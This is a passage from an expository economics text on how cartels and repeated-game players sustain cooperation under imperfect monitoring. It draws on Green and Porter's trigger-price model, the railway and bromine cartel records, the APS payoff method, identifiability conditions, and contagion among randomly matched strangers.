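The two-firm example suggests why. If each firm produces 31 tonnes instead of 30, its profit falls by $2, from $1,800 to $1,798, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. But a firm's gain from raising its own output slightly falls by a tenth, from $30 a tonne to $27. With less temptation to deter, the firms can have fewer or shorter wars, which is worth the small loss of profit in normal rounds. Stigler had expected a similar compromise where detection is poor, and Porter derived it from the firms' own calculation of costs and benefits.

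Porter also found that the best total output never falls when the variance of demand or the number of firms rises. More variable demand makes a low price weaker evidence of overproduction, so the same amount of deterrence brings more false alarms.

The number of firms matters because of the incentive condition. At a given total output and price, an extra tonne lowers the price by the same amount whether the industry has three firms or thirty, so it adds equally to the risk of a price war. The firm that sells the tonne earns at least as much from it in the larger industry. But each of thirty firms has only about a thirtieth of the joint profit to lose in a war, compared with a third for each of three firms, so a threat that restrains three firms is too weak to restrain thirty. As the number of firms grows without limit, Porter's best output reaches the total Cournot output, and trigger strategies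 no longer achieve any restraint.

This differs from the perfect-monitoring result that Wolitzky describes, in which a larger group need not be more patient as long as each member's temptation and stake stay about the same size. In Porter's market, each firm's stake shrinks with its share, and firms can never tell from the price which of them overproduced.

### Collective punishment and simple triggers

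Green and Porter acknowledged that their conditions are restrictive and that few industries would fit the model directly. Even the assumption that demand shocks are independent from one round to the next excludes some ordinary markets. The economist James Friedman suggested to them that shocks should carry over if the good is durable, since buyers can bring a purchase forward or put it off. Green and Porter kept the shocks independent to simplify the analysis.

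The condition that output is the only choice matters more for restraint in general. It rules out targeted punishment, so every firm loses profit whenever a low price sets off a price war. If the signal gave even a rough indication of who had overproduced, the firms could shift some sales from the suspect to the others and avoid much of the waste. Later work on public signals explored this possibility.

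A war of fixed length is also not necessarily the best collective punishment. Green and Porter mention that firms might fight for longer when the price falls further below the trigger. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that the best equilibria in which all firms behave alike can have a different but equally simple form, with only two levels of output and two sets of prices that trigger switches between them. In Ellison's description of these schemes, a sufficiently low price ends a war as well as starting one. Firms therefore have a reason to produce heavily during a war, because pushing the price down lets them return to collusion.

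## Cartel records, 1983 to 2013: do price wars follow the theory?

Porter studied the Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel that set the rates for carrying grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It had three to five members at any time. Because it was legal, it could hire a manager, Albert Fink, to announce the official rate. Ellison explains in another MIT lecture that Fink also paid people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railways therefore knew how much each of them carried, but not whether a rival was secretly charging some shippers less than the official rate.

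*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) uses 328 weekly observations of the grain rate and total tonnage, from January 1880 to April 1886. Newspapers reported when a price war was under way. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than trains, but ice closed the lakes every winter. When the lakes reopened, the railways lost traffic for a reason unrelated to collusion, which makes it easier to separate changes in demand from changes in the cartel's behaviour.

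The cartel does not match Green and Porter's model exactly, because firms in the model see a common price but not one another's output. Porter tested a broader prediction, that a cartel with imperfect information will alternate between collusion and price wars.

### Two kinds of week

Porter estimated two equations together. In the demand equation, tonnage depends on the rate, the month and whether the lakes are open. In the pricing equation, the rate depends on tonnage, on which railways are operating, and on whether the cartel is colluding that week. Collusion raises the rate by a fixed percentage.

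He doubted the accuracy of newspaper reports about which weeks were collusive, so he also used a switching regression, which sorts the weeks by their prices and quantities. Ellison compares it to studying ice cream sales on a beach without weather records. At any given price, sales cluster around one line on sunny days and a lower line on rainy days. A computer can search for the two lines, and the share of days on each, that make the observed sales most likely, then calculate the probability that each day was sunny. The method works only if the researcher assumes a shape for the random errors, usually a bell curve. Without that assumption, two lines with ordinary errors look the same as one line whose errors cluster around two values.

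Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, re-estimated Porter's equations. They also classified the weeks a third way, using an 1893 US Senate report that recorded when the cartel kept to the recommended rate. Solving each pair of equations gives these differences between collusive weeks and price wars.

| Source of the classification | Collusive weeks | Rate when colluding | Tonnage when colluding |
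|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 203 of 328 | 36% higher | 20% lower |
| Senate report | 251 of 328 | 52% higher | 27% lower |
| Switching regression | 246 of 328 | 68% higher | 37% lower |

The gap is large in every row, though its size depends on the classification. Porter also tested and rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs could explain all the movements in price and tonnage without any switch in behaviour.

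In the switching regression, a 1% rise in the rate reduces tonnage by only about 0.9%, so a monopolist would have raised the rate further, earning more revenue from less traffic. The cartel therefore seems to have kept its rate below the monopoly price, as the best cartel in Porter's theory does to reduce the temptation to cheat. But the rate would also have been below the monopoly price if the railways could not agree on a higher one or enforce it.

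Rejecting a single regime does not show why the regimes changed. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railway cartels kept failing because their members cheated. *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein 1996) reports that Fink himself called the arrangement a "house of cards". The data include the official rate but not secret discounts, so they cannot show whether anyone cheated before a war.

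### What set off the railway wars

Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) compared Green and Porter's explanation with Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's from 1986. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can see how strong demand is. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom, because a firm that cheats can win a lot of business at once and will be punished later, when demand is weaker. The cartel therefore lowers its price during booms to keep its members from cheating. An outsider might mistake this for a price war, although the firms are still colluding and can easily see what the others do.

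Ellison found some support for Green and Porter. As Mariuzzo and Walsh describe his results, random shocks to demand tended to set off the price wars. He also looked for evidence that railways had given secret discounts. A railway that gave them should have carried an unusually large share of the grain, so he constructed four measures of unusual market shares. He found little evidence on any of the measures that unusual shares triggered wars.

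This makes it less likely that the wars were responses to cheating, but it also raises a difficulty for the theory. A cartel that wants to deter cheating while losing as little profit as possible should punish when the evidence of cheating is strongest. The railways counted one another's cars, so a sudden gain by one railway was better evidence of cheating than a change in demand that affected them all. If they ignored market shares and started price wars after general shocks to demand, either they used their information badly or the wars were not punishments.

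Mariuzzo and Walsh looked to the grain market for the source of the shocks. They compared the New York corn price that traders expected, based on futures contracts, with the actual price a week later. The cartel was more likely to become unstable when the actual price was higher than expected. A surprise of one standard deviation raised that probability by about 3 percentage points in the short run and over 15 in the long run. Predictable seasonal changes did not set off price wars, but they did affect the cartel's markup over cost. Unusual market shares again made no significant difference.

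Mariuzzo and Walsh see this as support for Green and Porter, but the surprise was a boom, and in the simplest version of the model weak demand triggers the war. They argue that each railway saw the boom in New York, noticed that it had not profited, and might have suspected the others of cheating because it could not see their prices. That is possible, but a sudden boom also makes cheating more tempting, as Rotemberg and Saloner argued. The finding is stronger evidence for a link between surprises and wars than for any particular account of what the railways were thinking.

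Other explanations do not depend on poor monitoring. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks left until the lakes opened, demand shocks and the entry of new railways all helped explain the cartel's winter price cuts. *The JEC Revisited* points to debt, which can lower a firm's discount factor by making it value money now over profits later. The members of a cartel of express companies in the same period were creditors, and their agreement never broke down. But two cartels are too few to separate the effect of debt from that of their other differences.

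### The bromine cartel's letters

Levenstein read the contracts, letters and internal memos of firms that produced or sold bromine, then used mainly in sedatives, rather than inferring the firms' motives from prices. American and German producers colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914 and fought six price wars.

| Price war | Length in weeks | Fall in price | What started it | Main problem |
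|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | Germans cut prices to get Americans out of Europe | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | Germans believed Americans were exporting to Europe | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | Contracts expired and the parties disagreed on new terms | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Dow signed up new distributors | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | None | Some distributors refused to follow a price rise | Bargaining |
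| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | Germans retaliated against Dow's exports to Europe | Bargaining |

Levenstein attributes only the wars of 1888 and 1902 to monitoring problems. Together they lasted 18 weeks, about 5% of the total time at war. In 1888 the Germans thought that the Americans had broken an agreement to stay out of Europe, but customers may have resold the bromides that the Germans had seen. In 1902 the Dow Chemical Company's former distributors cut their prices because they expected Dow's new distributors to undercut them. Neither side seems to have intended to break the agreement in either case.

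These were false alarms, but the bromine firms really suspected one another, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model. They stopped fighting after exchanging letters that cleared up the misunderstanding. Prices also fell less than the model predicts, to 32.5 cents a pound in 1888 and 25 cents in 1902, while Levenstein estimates a Cournot price of about 21 cents. She calls these wars short and mild, but a 43% fall in six weeks is not mild.

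In most of the other wars, a firm cut its price openly to get a better deal. Railways did this too. The Chicago and Grand Trunk, a Canadian line, slashed its rates to protest its allotted share of the livestock traffic, and returned to the cartel's rates after arbitrators took its side. Better monitoring would not have prevented such a war, because the firm wanted the others to notice its price cut.

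The longest bromine war began with real cheating. In 1902 Dow agreed to stay out of Europe, then secretly began exporting there. The Germans first cut their European prices. When that failed to drive Dow out, they offered bromides in New York in 1905 at half the going price. Dow held back its American stock and sold more in Europe instead. By then, both sides knew what the other was doing and were fighting over how to divide the market, which is why Levenstein classifies the war as bargaining. It ended in 1908, after nearly four years, with better terms for Dow, including up to $32,000 a year for leaving Europe. Dow therefore gained after breaking the agreement, whereas a punishment is supposed to make cheating unprofitable.

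The threat of a price war helped the cartel more than most of its actual price wars did. In 1896 the Midland Chemical Company, Dow's predecessor, wanted to sell far more than its quota allowed. Its managers believed that the cartel's distributors had stockpiled 800,000 pounds of bromine and would dump it on the market if Midland left. Midland's treasurer predicted that the company would come out of a price war with "feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken". Midland accepted a limit of 200,000 pounds a year, although it could produce over 350,000.

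The outbreak of the First World War provides a further test, because it left the German producers unable to punish Herbert Dow. As the theory of repeated games predicts, he stopped keeping to their agreement. On 3 August 1914 he offered bromides to two British firms, and two days later he raised his prices without notifying the Germans. He wanted to suspend the agreement until they could deliver again.

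The firms also learned to watch one another more closely. After the misunderstanding of 1902, they agreed not to undercut the price published in a trade journal, which gave everyone the same reference point. Under the 1908 agreement, Dow and the Germans chemically analysed bromides that turned up on the wrong continent to find out who had made them. Dow deliberately kept its American product less pure than the German one, which made the two easier to tell apart. When they identified a breach, the offender paid the other side, so a targeted punishment replaced the collective one of a price war. The contract still provided for price wars, but the firms never started one before the agreement ended in 1914.

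### How long cartels last and why they end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares case histories from 19 industries, including bromine, with studies of larger samples. The typical cartel lasted five to six years, though many collapsed within a year and a few survived for decades. In a study the paper cites, about 60% of new American firms closed within five years. Cartels therefore seem no more fragile than ordinary young businesses, although Stigler's followers expected cheating to make cartels inherently unstable.

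Measuring how long a cartel lasted requires deciding whether a price war ends it. If a war is part of an agreement that continues, as Green and Porter suggest, the Joint Executive Committee lasted at least six years. Levenstein and Suslow instead count separate periods of cooperation, which lasted less than two years on average, the shortest in their case studies. They think the cartel was unsuccessful and that economists have drawn too many lessons about successful collusion from it.

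Entry by new firms ended just over a third of the cartel episodes in the case studies, and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. Wars between countries and legal action together accounted for another quarter. Cheating ended only three of the 50 episodes. It appears to matter more in the larger samples, where cheating and disagreement were blamed for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but these figures include open disputes as well as secret breaches.

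The low figure for cheating counts against the idea that secret price cuts usually destroy established cartels. Detection may still matter, since cartels may have lasted because they could detect cheating, and firms that expected to be unable to detect it may never have formed one. The low figure also fits Green and Porter's model, in which firms never cheat in equilibrium, but under that model price wars should be a common way to maintain discipline, and in the case studies they usually were not. Members of the American sugar cartel, for example, mostly ignored violations or matched them, and the cartel's institute heard the accused firm's defence.

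Studies of demand shocks give mixed results. Andrew Dick found that American export cartels were more likely to end in predictable downturns, but that unexpected changes in demand made no difference. Valerie Suslow found that unexpected changes did destabilise international cartels between the world wars. Only Suslow's result supports the idea that cartels struggle because they cannot tell weak demand from cheating.

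All these figures come from discovered or documented cartels. Levenstein and Suslow warn that prosecutors effectively choose some of the samples, and nobody knows whether the cartels they catch resemble those that escape. Historians prefer cartels with good archives and interesting histories. In the case studies, the mean duration was 14 years and the median was six, because a few cartels lasted much longer than the rest. Attempts that failed immediately often left no trace, which makes cartels look more durable than they are. But a cartel that stays hidden for decades may never enter the data.

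### Paying for better information

Many cartels dealt with uncertainty by gathering information. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so members had no prices of their own to cut. Others hired outsiders to collect figures. Members of a European cartonboard cartel reported their orders, production, sales and capacity use to Fides, a Swiss company, which sent back the totals. A firm that knows its own sales and the industry total can tell whether it lost business to weak demand or to rivals, but not which rival gained.

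*Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) reports that members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales figures. Sales were easier to verify than privately negotiated prices.

But accurate sales figures do not make a price war an effective deterrent. Suppose two firms compete for ten customers, who are equally likely to choose either firm if the prices are the same. The firms agree to start a price war whenever one of them wins eight or more customers. If both charge the agreed price, each has a 5.5% chance of winning that many, and the chance of a war is 10.9%.

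If one firm secretly cuts its price slightly, its chance of winning each customer rises to 51%. Its chance of winning eight or more rises to 6.2%, but its rival's falls to 4.8%. The total is 11.0%, almost the same as before. For very small price cuts the two effects cancel exactly, so the threat of a price war does not discourage them.

Harrington and Skrzypacz proved that, in a wide class of markets with fixed total demand, firms cannot keep prices above the competitive level if every firm suffers the same punishment, however patient they are. If total demand responds only slightly to price, they can raise prices only slightly. The Joint Executive Committee also had reliable sales figures and secret prices, but demand for rail transport responded to the rate, so the theorem does not rule out that its price wars deterred cheating.

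Cartels can solve this by making the firm that sold too much pay the one that sold too little. A secret discount then increases the cheat's expected payment and reduces its rival's, so the two effects no longer cancel. In the citric acid cartel, a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had fallen short, in the following year. The lysine producers had the same arrangement, so they could be relaxed about prices. At a 1994 meeting, an executive of the American producer Archer Daniels Midland told the others that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for."

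These payments depend on honest sales figures, because a firm that under-reports its sales can avoid paying. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that the cartel knows every firm's true sales and leave the incentive to lie for later work. The citric acid producers evidently thought the problem serious enough to pay for an audit.

The audits and the bromine letters leave little doubt that firms worried about undetected cheating and spent money to prevent it. It is harder to say how much restraint they would have lost without that spending, because cartels choose how closely to monitor their members. A cartel has more reason to hire auditors if its members have already caught each other cheating than if they trust each other. Audited cartels might therefore last no longer than others even if the audits worked. Measuring the effect of detection requires changing the quality of the signal while keeping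 the players and the temptation to cheat the same, which is much easier in a laboratory experiment than with historical records.

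## Public signals, 1986 to 2007: how much cooperation noisy evidence allows

In a model, an economist can make the evidence noisier, hold the temptation to defect fixed, and calculate the most the players can earn, which is not possible with cartel records. Green and Porter considered only trigger prices followed by price wars of fixed length, so they did not find that maximum. Players could base their actions on past signals in infinitely many other ways, some of which might waste less profit.

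### Splitting a payoff into today and the future

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti found a way to search through all these rules at once. In 1986, Abreu and colleagues reduced Green and Porter's repeated game to a family of one-round games. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed the method for repeated games more generally. It splits a player's average payoff per round into two parts:

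**payoff = (1 − delta) × today's payoff + delta × promised payoff.**

A player's promised payoff is their average payoff from the next round on, and it can depend on today's signal. The promises must leave no player able to gain by acting differently today. The players must also be able to keep the promises, so each promised payoff must be an equilibrium payoff.

Testing a whole set of payoffs together avoids the apparent circularity of having to know the equilibrium payoffs in order to find them. Suppose the players can produce every payoff in the set from some actions today and promises of future payoffs from the same set. They can then keep each promise through actions and further promises, and so on for ever, so every payoff in the set is an equilibrium payoff. Abreu and colleagues call such a set self-generating. The set must be bounded, because otherwise the players could keep promising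 ever larger payoffs without delivering them.

The idea also gives a way to compute the equilibrium payoffs. The procedure starts with every payoff the game allows, removes those that require promising future payoffs outside the current set, and repeats. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are never removed.

The method assumes that players act only on the public signals, so they always agree on which promise is in force. If they also treat one another alike after every signal, they need only two promises, the best equilibrium payoff and the worst. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0. Instead of promising 0.6, the players can hold a public lottery that selects the best payoff with probability 3/4 and the worst with probability 1/4. The average is still 0.6, so nobody's incentives change.

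### The best payoff with a good-or-bad signal

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma see a good or bad public signal after each round. As before, q is the false alarm rate. The alarm rate, r, is the higher chance of a bad signal when one player defects. Let V be the best symmetric payoff. The worst is 0, which results from permanent defection.

After a good signal the players carry on, since anything else would waste payoff. After a bad one they switch to permanent defection with probability x, decided by a public lottery. The value of the arrangement therefore satisfies

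**V = (1 − delta) + delta(1 − qx)V.**

A defection gains g today and raises the chance of a bad signal from q to r. It does not pay if

**(1 − delta)g ≤ delta(r − q)xV.**

The players want x to be as small as this condition allows, so the two sides are equal at the best arrangement, and delta × xV = (1 − delta)g/(r − q). Putting this into the value equation and dividing by 1 − delta gives V = 1 − qg/(r − q). With L = r/q, this becomes

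**V = 1 − g/(L − 1).**

The risk of a breakdown acts like a fine of g/(r − q) after each bad signal, measured in units of the payoff from one round of mutual restraint. The fine is just large enough to cancel the gain from defecting. But players who keep to the agreement also incur it in a share q of all rounds, and their loss is not transferred to anyone else.

The table shows three cases with g = 0.5.

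| False alarm rate (q) | Alarm rate (r) | Likelihood ratio (L) | Fine | Best payoff (V) | Smallest delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.667 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | None |

The last column comes from the requirement that x not exceed 1, so delta must be at least g/(r − q + g(1 − q)). With perfect monitoring, where q = 0 and r = 1, this bound is the familiar g/(1 + g).

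In the third case, players who always restrain incur a fine of 5 in one round out of five, which cancels their entire gain from restraint. No arrangement that treats the players alike can sustain restraint once g reaches L − 1, so a bad signal must be more than 1 + g times as likely after a defection as after mutual restraint. The loss from restraining alone, l, does not affect this result because the calculation assumes that a player's partner restrains.

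The formula also explains the earlier result for two firms that quote secret prices to one customer. Undercutting doubles a firm's profit and leaves its rival without a sale, so g = 1 and r = 1, and the formula gives (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

### Why patience does not remove the loss

Delta does not appear in the formula for V. In the first case, players with a delta of 0.9 abandon restraint after about one bad signal in six, and restraint lasts 63 rounds on average. With a delta of 0.99, they need to abandon it after only one bad signal in 69, and it lasts about 690 rounds. Both pairs still get 0.875 because, as with the two pricing firms, the extra weight on later rounds cancels the benefit of longer restraint.

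A punishment worse than mutual defection would not help patient players either. They could use it less often, but the average loss from punishment would have to stay the same to deter a defection, and they would still suffer it after false alarms. Harsher punishment would only let less patient players sustain the same payoff.

Better evidence raises V. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that if the players can use public lotteries, a more precise public signal never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs and can enlarge it. One signal is more precise than another if adding random errors to the first produces the second. For example, reversing one signal in eight at random turns the first case in the table into the second and lowers V from 0.875 to 0.667.

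Wolitzky presents a short proof. Players with the precise signal could add the errors themselves, by drawing lots in public, and then follow any equilibrium of the game with the poor signal, so they can still reach every equilibrium payoff of that game. The precise signal can add worse payoffs as well as better ones, because better evidence also makes some harsh arrangements enforceable. The theorem therefore does not predict that players with better evidence will cooperate more.

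### Acting only on strong evidence

Patience can help when the signal has many possible values, as a market price does, because the players can choose how low the signal must be to count as an alarm. Suppose the signal follows a bell curve, one defection lowers its average by one standard deviation, and g is again 0.5.

| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations below the honest average | False alarm rate | Alarm rate after a defection | L | Best payoff | Smallest delta |
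|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A stricter threshold misses most defections, so the punishment must be severe and the players must care a lot about the future, but false alarms reduce the payoff less. The best payoff approaches 1 as the players become more patient and move the threshold further out.

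This is a second reason why the best schemes go to extremes. Pearce's 1992 survey, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), explains that milder punishments would have to follow a wider range of signals, which distinguish less well between good and bad behaviour. The same passage reports Porter's finding that a cartel using trigger prices often does best if its price wars are permanent. Permanent wars destroyed nearly all the profit in the earlier example of a cartel with weekly prices, but that calculation kept the trigger fixed. A cartel that makes its wars permanent should also lower the trigger so that they seldom start.

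### Partners who can't tell who shirked

In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) showed that some losses persist in every equilibrium, including those that treat the players differently. In their example, two partners work on a project that either succeeds or fails, and neither sees how hard the other works. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and a partner's effort a reduces that partner's own payoff by c × a².

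With c = 2.8, the two partners would do best if each put in an effort of 0.357, for an average payoff of 0.357 each. In a single round they work only half as hard and get 0.268 each. Repeating the game raises their average to at most 0.30, whatever the discount factor, which is just over a third of the possible improvement.

In the arrangement that reaches 0.30, each partner makes an effort of 0.5, which guarantees success, so if the project fails, somebody must have shirked. After a failure, both return permanently to their one-round efforts. The arrangement is wasteful because each partner makes 40% more effort than would be best. At the best effort, however, the project would fail 29% of the time even when nobody shirked, and the partners would have to punish those failures too.

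If the players do not discount the future at all, the loss disappears and they can achieve any efficient payoff that improves on the one-round equilibrium, but even a tiny discount rate restores the full loss.

This problem does not arise between an employer and a worker when only the worker's effort is hidden. Radner and colleagues explain that a player whose actions are hard to see needs rewards after good results as well as punishments after bad ones. The employer can reward the worker by accepting a smaller payoff. When both players' efforts are hidden, both must be rewarded after the same success and punished after the same failure, so neither can accept a smaller payoff to reward the other.

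### Making the suspect pay

Targeted punishment can avoid most of this waste by moving payoff from the suspect to the other players. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) sets out the identifiability condition that the public signal must meet. For any two players, a deviation by one must produce different probabilities of public outcomes than a deviation by the other.

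Suppose two business partners serve different customers, and a public register records complaints about each partner. In any round, a partner who works properly receives a complaint with probability 0.1, and one who shirks receives one with probability 0.5. The complaints are independent.

| | No complaints | Only about A | Only about B | About both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
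| A shirks | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| B shirks | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |

The last two rows differ, so the condition holds. If the register recorded only whether anyone had complained, both rows would show 45% and 55%, and nobody could tell from the probabilities which partner had shirked.

Suppose instead that a partner whose work draws a complaint pays the other 1.25. Shirking gains 0.5 but raises the expected payment by the same amount, from 0.125 to 0.625, so the shirker is no better off. Innocent partners still pay after false alarms, but on average they receive as much as they pay, so each gets the full payoff of 1. If a partner refuses to pay, both shirk forever, and this threat enforces the payments when delta is at least 0.56.

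Partners who can't exchange money can shift future payoff instead. When the signal suggests that one of them shirked, that partner keeps working for a while as the other shirks. This lowers their total payoff, which is higher when both work. More patient partners need smaller shifts in average payoff, and the loss shrinks towards zero as patience increases. Fudenberg and colleagues used this to extend the folk theorem to noisy public signals.

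The usual mathematical version of the condition is slightly stronger, because it also rules out mixtures of deviations that look alike. If two players have two actions each, the signal must then have at least three values, so a good-or-bad signal fails however accurate it is.

Identifiability requires only that the probabilities differ, however slightly. Suppose a partner who works draws complaints with probability 0.50 and one who shirks with probability 0.51. Collective punishment would fail because L is only 1.02. Payments between the partners could still give each a payoff of 1, but each payment would have to be 50 times the value of a round of cooperation, and delta would have to be at least 0.98. Under the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation, but when the evidence is weak they may need to be very patient.

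To set the payments, the players also need to know how often innocent people attract complaints. In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) dropped the assumption that players know this. They found conditions under which patient players can do about as well as if they had known the probabilities from the start.

Whether a real group meets the identifiability condition depends on what it can observe. Green and Porter's firms fail it because they all see a single price. If their products differ and each has its own price, the pattern of prices can indicate which firm deviated. Demougin and Fishman showed in *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that, under a technical assumption, side payments can then produce the efficient outcome. Punishment is easiest to target when there is a separate, independent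 signal about each player, as with the complaints register. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) describes this case as very special, though the case includes relationships in which only one side's actions are hidden.

### Why late news can help

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that getting evidence earlier can make cooperation harder, although Kandori's theorem might suggest the opposite. With perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and faster reporting all make cooperation easier, because each makes the response to a defection matter more. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but when the rate is already low, shorter rounds and faster reporting make cooperation harder.

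The hopeless case of q = 0.2, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5 shows how a delay can help. Suppose the players see the signals only after every second round, two at a time, and punish only if both are bad. The probability of two bad signals is 0.04 if everyone restrains and 0.06 if one player defects once, so a penalty of 0.5/0.02 = 25 deters a single defection. Defecting in both rounds raises the probability to 0.09, which adds 1.25 to the expected penalty for a gain of 1, so the same penalty deters that too.

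Players who restrain throughout expect to pay 0.04 × 25 = 1 every two rounds, or 0.5 a round. They keep an average payoff of 0.5, whereas with immediate reports they would keep nothing. If the signals come out after every fourth round and the players punish only when all four are bad, they keep 0.75. For very patient players and reports every T rounds, the formula becomes

**V = 1 − g/(T(L − 1)).**

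The delay reduces the payoff lost to punishment because one possible punishment deters defections in all T rounds. It works only if the players don't see the signals early. If they knew that the first signal in a pair was good, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would defect in the second round. The players must also be very patient, because the required fine grows fivefold with each extra round, to 625 for reports every fourth round.

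Shorter rounds weaken the evidence in a different way, and the effect depends on the kind of news. Wolitzky compares rare accidents with rare successes. If defections cause accidents, an accident remains strong evidence even when the players review the record every minute. As rounds get shorter, the best symmetric payoff approaches 1 − g/(L − 1), where L is now the accident rate after a defection divided by the normal rate.

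If restraint produces successes instead, the players can only punish a lack of them. Suppose that the daily chance of a success is 1% when both players do their part and 0.5% when one does not. A day without a success is then almost equally likely either way, so L is about 1.005. If the players choose their actions every day, restraint fails unless g is below 0.005, however patient they are. With g = 0.5, they would have to fix their actions for at least 81 days at a time before a lack of success became strong enough evidence that one of them had not done their part.

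### Firms that react too quickly

Many signals, such as market prices, drift up and down without sudden events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied this case in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). They proved that, in the limit of ever shorter rounds, two firms cannot earn more than the Cournot profit if noisy news arrives continuously, the firms can adjust output quickly, and the price depends only on their total output.

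As rounds shorten, the gain from defecting in one round shrinks in proportion to the length of the round. The evidence from one round also weakens, but the shift in the average price, measured in standard deviations, shrinks only with the square root of that length. However, the firms need evidence with a particular likelihood ratio, and such evidence becomes rare much faster than the gain shrinks.

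Suppose that a month-long defection lowers the average price by one standard deviation of its random variation, and that g = 0.5, so L must exceed 1.5. If rounds last a month, any price below the honest average is sufficient evidence. If they last a day, the price must be about 1.9 standard deviations below that average. If they last an hour, it must be almost 11 below, which practically never happens even when a firm defects. Moving from monthly to hourly rounds puts about 720 times as many future rounds at stake, but that increase is far too small to offset how rarely such a price occurs. If the firms react to weaker evidence, false alarms use up all the profit from restraint.

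In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, each firm earns 0.111 a year in the Cournot equilibrium and would earn 0.125 from perfect collusion. With an interest rate of 10% and 100 output decisions a year, each can earn no more than 0.113. The firms do better with fewer decisions, but only up to a point, because when outputs stay fixed for very long, a firm can profit from a defection before its rival can respond.

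Shifting payoff between the firms does not help them cooperate. Suppose they take turns supplying the whole market, and a low price lengthens the current supplier's turn. The idle firm then has a reason to stay idle, but the supplier has a reason to overproduce and push the price down. Payments between the firms create the same conflict. Because the price responds only to total output, any payment that encourages one firm to restrain its output gives the other an equally strong incentive to defect.

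Taking turns can work if the favoured player has no further way to defect. Take q = 0.2 and r = 0.3 again, with g = l = 0.5 and a 0.4 probability of a bad signal when both defect. One player restrains while the other defects, and a bad signal extends the restrainer's turn. The other player might want a longer turn but is already defecting, so can't defect further to get it. If they are patient enough, each can average close to 0.5, although restraint by both at once would be impossible. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find a similar exception for firms. If each can produce no more than the monopoly output, the active firm can't overproduce, and payments between the firms can sustain perfect collusion.

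They think their result helps explain why the lysine producers failed when they first tried to keep to a target price. The producers' later system of monthly sales reports and compensation did not meet two of the three conditions, because it identified the firm that had sold too much and information arrived more slowly. This fits the theory, but the producers changed too much at once for us to tell whether the speed of information had been the problem.

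Continuous noise does not rule out cooperation in general. Wolitzky's *Lecture 8* (2024) notes that partial cooperation is typically possible when the information in each round shrinks at the same rate as the discount rate. The impossibility result also covers only strategies based on the public price alone and certain private strategies that Sannikov and Skrzypacz considered. According to Wolitzky, Rahman showed in 2014 that firms in the same market can collude if their strategies can also depend on private knowledge of their own past output.

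## Kandori and Ellison, 1992 to 1994: punishment among strangers

In all the models so far, the same players face one another in every round. In a market town or on a trading website, people deal with many different partners, and a cheat may not meet the same victim again for years, so the victim has little chance to retaliate. A would-be cheat will hold back only if other people, who did not see the offence, will respond to it.

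Economists study this problem with random matching. An even number of people, N, pair off at random in each round, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each person sees their own partner's action perfectly and learns nothing about the other pairs. Monitoring is therefore private, but it differs from that of Stigler's sellers, who had a noisy clue about every rival. In the anonymous version, people also can't tell who their partner is.

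### How contagion deters a defector

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community of strangers can sustain restraint even if each member knows only their own experience. In the strategy Pei describes in *Lecture 16* (2023), each member cooperates until someone defects in one of their matches, and from then on defects against everyone. Economists call this a contagion strategy because defection spreads like an infection.

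In an example with ten people and g and l both at 0.5, one person defects in round 1 and keeps defecting. Her partner switches to defection, which makes two defectors. In round 2 the two meet each other with probability 1/9, in which case nobody new switches. Otherwise each meets someone who is still cooperating, and the number of defectors doubles to four. After that, defectors meet one another more often, so defection spreads more slowly.

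| Round | Chance that the first defector meets a restrainer | Average number of defectors afterwards | Chance that all ten now defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 3.8 | 0% |
| 3 | 69% | 6.3 | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 8.7 | 49% |
| 5 | 14% | 9.7 | 87% |
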